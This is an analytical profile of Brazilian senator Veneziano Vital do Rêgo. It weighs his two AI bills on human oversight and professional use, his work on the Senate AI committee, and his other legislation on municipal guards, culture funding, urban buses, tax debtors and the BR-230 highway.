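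By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In late August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still promoting the bill during the campaign. The bill's last confirmed status is from 1 October 2026, when Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described PL 2338 as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached.

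## The place of AI in his legislative record

AI is a small part of Veneziano's work in the Senate. He wrote two bills on it and sat on the committee that examined them. Most of his other prominent work concerns policing, culture, taxes and transport, and in Paraíba he has received credit for helping to get a highway widened.

Filing a bill is easy, so the number a senator files is a poor guide to what matters to them. Congresso em Foco counted 885 bills from senators in 2021, an average of about eleven each, and PL 872/2021 was one of them. The measures a senator steers through a committee or to a vote, including those that other people wrote, are better evidence.

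### Guards, culture, buses and tax debtors

Veneziano's most ambitious proposal is PEC 37/2022, a constitutional amendment on municipal guards. Article 144 of the constitution lists the bodies responsible for public security, such as the federal police and the state forces. It mentions municipal guards only in a later paragraph, which allows cities to create them to protect municipal property and services. The amendment would add guards and traffic officers to the main list. Guards already patrol the streets in many cities, but courts had disagreed for years about the extent of their powers. The Supreme Federal Court ruled in February 2025 that they may carry out street policing, and the Senate passed the amendment that May. It also needs the votes of three-fifths of the Chamber of Deputies in two rounds.

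In 2022 he was rapporteur for the second Aldir Blanc law, named after a songwriter who died of Covid-19. It gives states and cities R$3 billion a year in federal money to spend on culture for five years. The Senate approved the bill on 23 March, as Congresso em Foco reported. President Bolsonaro vetoed all of it, and Congress overrode the veto in July. The idea came from deputies led by Jandira Feghali, so Veneziano's part was to get their text through the Senate.

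He was also rapporteur for PL 3278/2021, Antonio Anastasia's bill on urban public transport. In many Brazilian cities, fares pay for most of the bus service, so when passengers leave, fares rise and more passengers leave. The bill separates the fare from what the city pays the operator, which makes it easier to cover the difference with public money. The subject relates to his record as a mayor, which includes a bus interchange. The Senate's infrastructure committee approved his version in late 2024.

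A fourth measure dealt with persistent tax debtors (*devedores contumazes*), companies that leave taxes unpaid as a way of doing business and can undercut competitors who pay. Eixos, an energy news site, reported that the Senate had two bills on the subject, one with Veneziano as rapporteur and the other with Efraim Filho, also from Paraíba. The Senate passed the bill assigned to Efraim in September 2025.

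Veneziano has favoured a large role for the state in economic policy. In 2019, while in the PSB, he opposed economy minister Paulo Guedes's plan to sell every state company and accused the government of weakening the whole structure of the state, according to the regional news site Informe Manaus. He also said that more than 90% of Brazilians did not know the details of the pension reform then before the Senate.

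### The BR-230 highway

The BR-230, Paraíba's main road, runs from the coast through Campina Grande to the *sertão*, the dry interior. The federal government planned to turn the stretch west of Campina Grande into a dual carriageway, but a problem at the federal audit court was delaying the start of work.

On 25 November 2021 Galdino (2021) asked the state assembly to record a vote of applause for Veneziano's "personal effort" in resolving the problem. He called the intervention important and necessary, but did not explain what the senator had done or what the court had objected to. Veneziano's brother was a member of the court at the time, though Galdino did not connect him with the case. Galdino was not a neutral judge, since he also wrote the bill honouring their father. His motion is good evidence that Veneziano had won local credit for the road, but weaker evidence that the work would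 have stayed blocked without him.

### AI for doctors, lawyers and judges

Veneziano filed his second AI bill, PL 266/2024, on 15 February 2024, almost three years after PL 872, which set out general principles for AI. The new bill would have added rules for three professions to the laws that already governed them. Gomes (2024) summarised it article by article in his report to the CTIA.

| Profession | Conditions for using AI | If someone breaks the rules | Who would regulate AI use |
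|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | A doctor supervises and keeps their autonomy | Illegal practice of medicine | Federal Council of Medicine |
| Lawyers | The lawyer stays independent, and only members of the bar perform acts reserved to lawyers | Illegal practice of law | Federal council of the bar association (OAB) |
| Judges | A judge reviews every ruling or order drafted with AI | The decision is void | No new regulator |

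Under the bill, AI could assist professionals in all three fields but not replace them. A radiologist, for example, could use software to find a shadow on a scan, but a clinic could not send patients the software's diagnosis without involving a doctor. A company outside the bar that sold legal advice written by a chatbot would be practising law illegally. The bill would also have made the illegal practice of law a crime under the Penal Code, which already criminalises practising medicine without a licence. Unlicensed lawyers face only a 1941 law on minor offences.

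This bill was more practical than PL 872. It named regulators for two of the professions and attached a consequence to each main rule. It also relied on existing bodies, which would have made it cheaper to apply than a general AI law.

The medical rule, at least as Gomes summarised it, was too broad. It treated the use of AI without a doctor's supervision as illegal practice, which could have covered people asking chatbots about their symptoms at home. A court would have had to decide whether the patient, the company or nobody had broken the law. The bill also gave much of the power to professional councils, which know the work but have an interest in protecting their members from cheaper competition.

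The rule for judges had a different problem. Judges already sign rulings their staff have drafted, and a signature does not prove the judge read the text closely. Gomes listed no duty to disclose the use of AI, so the losing party might never have learned they had a reason to challenge the decision.

The likely background to the bill is the spread of chatbots in law offices and courts during 2023. That year a federal judge's ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. On 30 November the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, set up a group to study whether generative AI in the judiciary needed rules, as Gomes (2024) noted in a longer version of the report. Veneziano filed his bill eleven weeks later. He is a lawyer and a lawyer's son, which may explain why the bill covers the legal profession as fully as medicine.

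On 21 February, six days after Veneziano filed the bill, the Senate's presidency added it to the package of AI bills before the CTIA. It lapsed with PL 872 in December 2024. By then the bar association had issued its own guidance on generative AI. In March 2025 the National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615, which lets judges use generative AI as support and leaves them responsible for their rulings. Part of what Veneziano wanted therefore came about through professional and judicial rules.

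### A seat on the AI committee

Veneziano was a full member of the CTIA from 15 August 2023. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024) lists 13 full members and 13 substitutes. Daniella Ribeiro and Efraim Filho were also full members at the start, so all three of Paraíba's senators had seats. Party blocs allocate committee seats, so membership alone is weak evidence of a personal interest.

The log in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 266, de 2024* (2024) gives a better idea of who worked on the text. It covers most of 2024, up to the committee's 24th meeting and the vote on the Senate floor. Members made 14 numbered requests in the committee that year, including requests to hold hearings, invite guests, and delay or speed up the vote. Veneziano made none of these requests and proposed no amendments in the committee during that period. Laércio Oliveira, another full member, proposed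 28 amendments and withdrew two.

Styvenson Valentim, who had two bills of his own in the package, also proposed no amendments in those months. Neither did Daniella Ribeiro, though she asked the committee to invite a guest. The log does not show who attended the hearings, asked questions or talked to Gomes in private, and Veneziano was busy as first vice-president of the Senate throughout. But amendments were the main formal way to change the text, and a member who wanted specific rules for doctors or judges in PL 2338/2023 could have proposed them that way. Veneziano had put his proposed rules in a separate bill, which the rapporteur then advised the Senate to shelve.

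### Amendment 243

Veneziano proposed only one amendment to the committee's substitute text. On the last day, 10 December 2024, he joined Rogério Carvalho of the PT and 12 other senators in submitting Amendment 243, which concerned children and adolescents. The file name in the Senado Federal record shows that the draft had been sent on 5 December, the day the committee approved Gomes's report.

Half of the 14 signatories belonged to the PT. The others came from six parties and included Damares Alves, who had been Bolsonaro's minister for women, family and human rights, and Magno Malta of the PL. Malta then voted against the AI bill as a whole. Child protection was evidently one of the few AI issues on which senators from opposite camps could work together.

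Beto Faro, the PT's leader in the Senate and another signatory, asked for a separate vote on the amendment. This procedure, called a *destaque*, lets senators decide on an amendment individually even if the rapporteur has advised against it. The record of PL 266 lists the request but does not show whether the amendment passed, failed or was dropped through an agreement. The bill that the Senate approved prohibits AI systems that help people produce or spread child sexual abuse material, but that prohibition may have come from another of the many revisions to Gomes's text.

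Veneziano is the sixth signatory, and Carvalho was the lead author. Veneziano took a position by signing, but signing probably required little work. In September 2025, Brazil passed a broader law on protecting children online, which began as a bill by Alessandro Vieira.

### What he has said about AI

Veneziano's views on AI are known mostly from his bills. The bills address the everyday risks of biased decisions, loss of privacy, unsafe systems and software doing a professional's work without supervision. He has no known statements on AI from 2025 or 2026, including on deepfakes, jobs or elections, although a Senate speech could easily have gone unreported.

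Veneziano Vital do Rêgo has made no known statement about catastrophic risk or about people losing control of advanced AI. PL 872 required tools for human intervention, but nothing in the bill suggests he had such scenarios in mind.

On 2 October 2026, two days before the election he was contesting, Paraíba's electoral court gave Meta six hours to remove comments from his Instagram posts. PB Agora's *Justiça Eleitoral determina remoção de comentários em perfil de Veneziano* (2026) reports that the comments came from profiles described as inauthentic and automated. The order was provisional, and automated accounts do not necessarily use AI, since a simple script can post the same comment repeatedly. The case shows that he had a practical reason to care about online manipulation, but it does not show what he thinks about AI.

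His campaign focused on subjects other than AI. At an event in Campina Grande on 18 August, he said that politics was a mission for him and that he had delivered results, while for some others it had become a business. PB Agora's *Veneziano critica “negócios” na política* (2026) reported that he also accused unnamed people of wanting to buy votes and seats.

### A lasting interest or a minor one?

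Vital do Rêgo's two AI bills suggest a lasting interest in the subject, as both call for human oversight. He filed the first in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a popular theme for legislators, and it sought to ensure that people could intervene in AI systems when necessary. The 2024 bill, the better of the two, specified who those people should be in medicine, law and the courts.

Veneziano was not the first senator to introduce an AI bill, and the core of his first one was not entirely new. Gomes observed that its list of duties is structured like the one in Valentim's PL 5691/2019, which already called for respect for autonomy, compatibility with social diversity and openness to democratic scrutiny. Veneziano also made little visible use of good opportunities to develop his ideas. He did not speak at the 2021 debate on his own bill, and he left the detailed work on the 2024 text to others.

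The evidence better supports the view that AI is a subject he has returned to occasionally, in a career centred on cities, public services and money for Paraíba. His AI bills seem sincere, but he put more visible work into the transport bill, where he had to rewrite another senator's text and get a committee to accept it.
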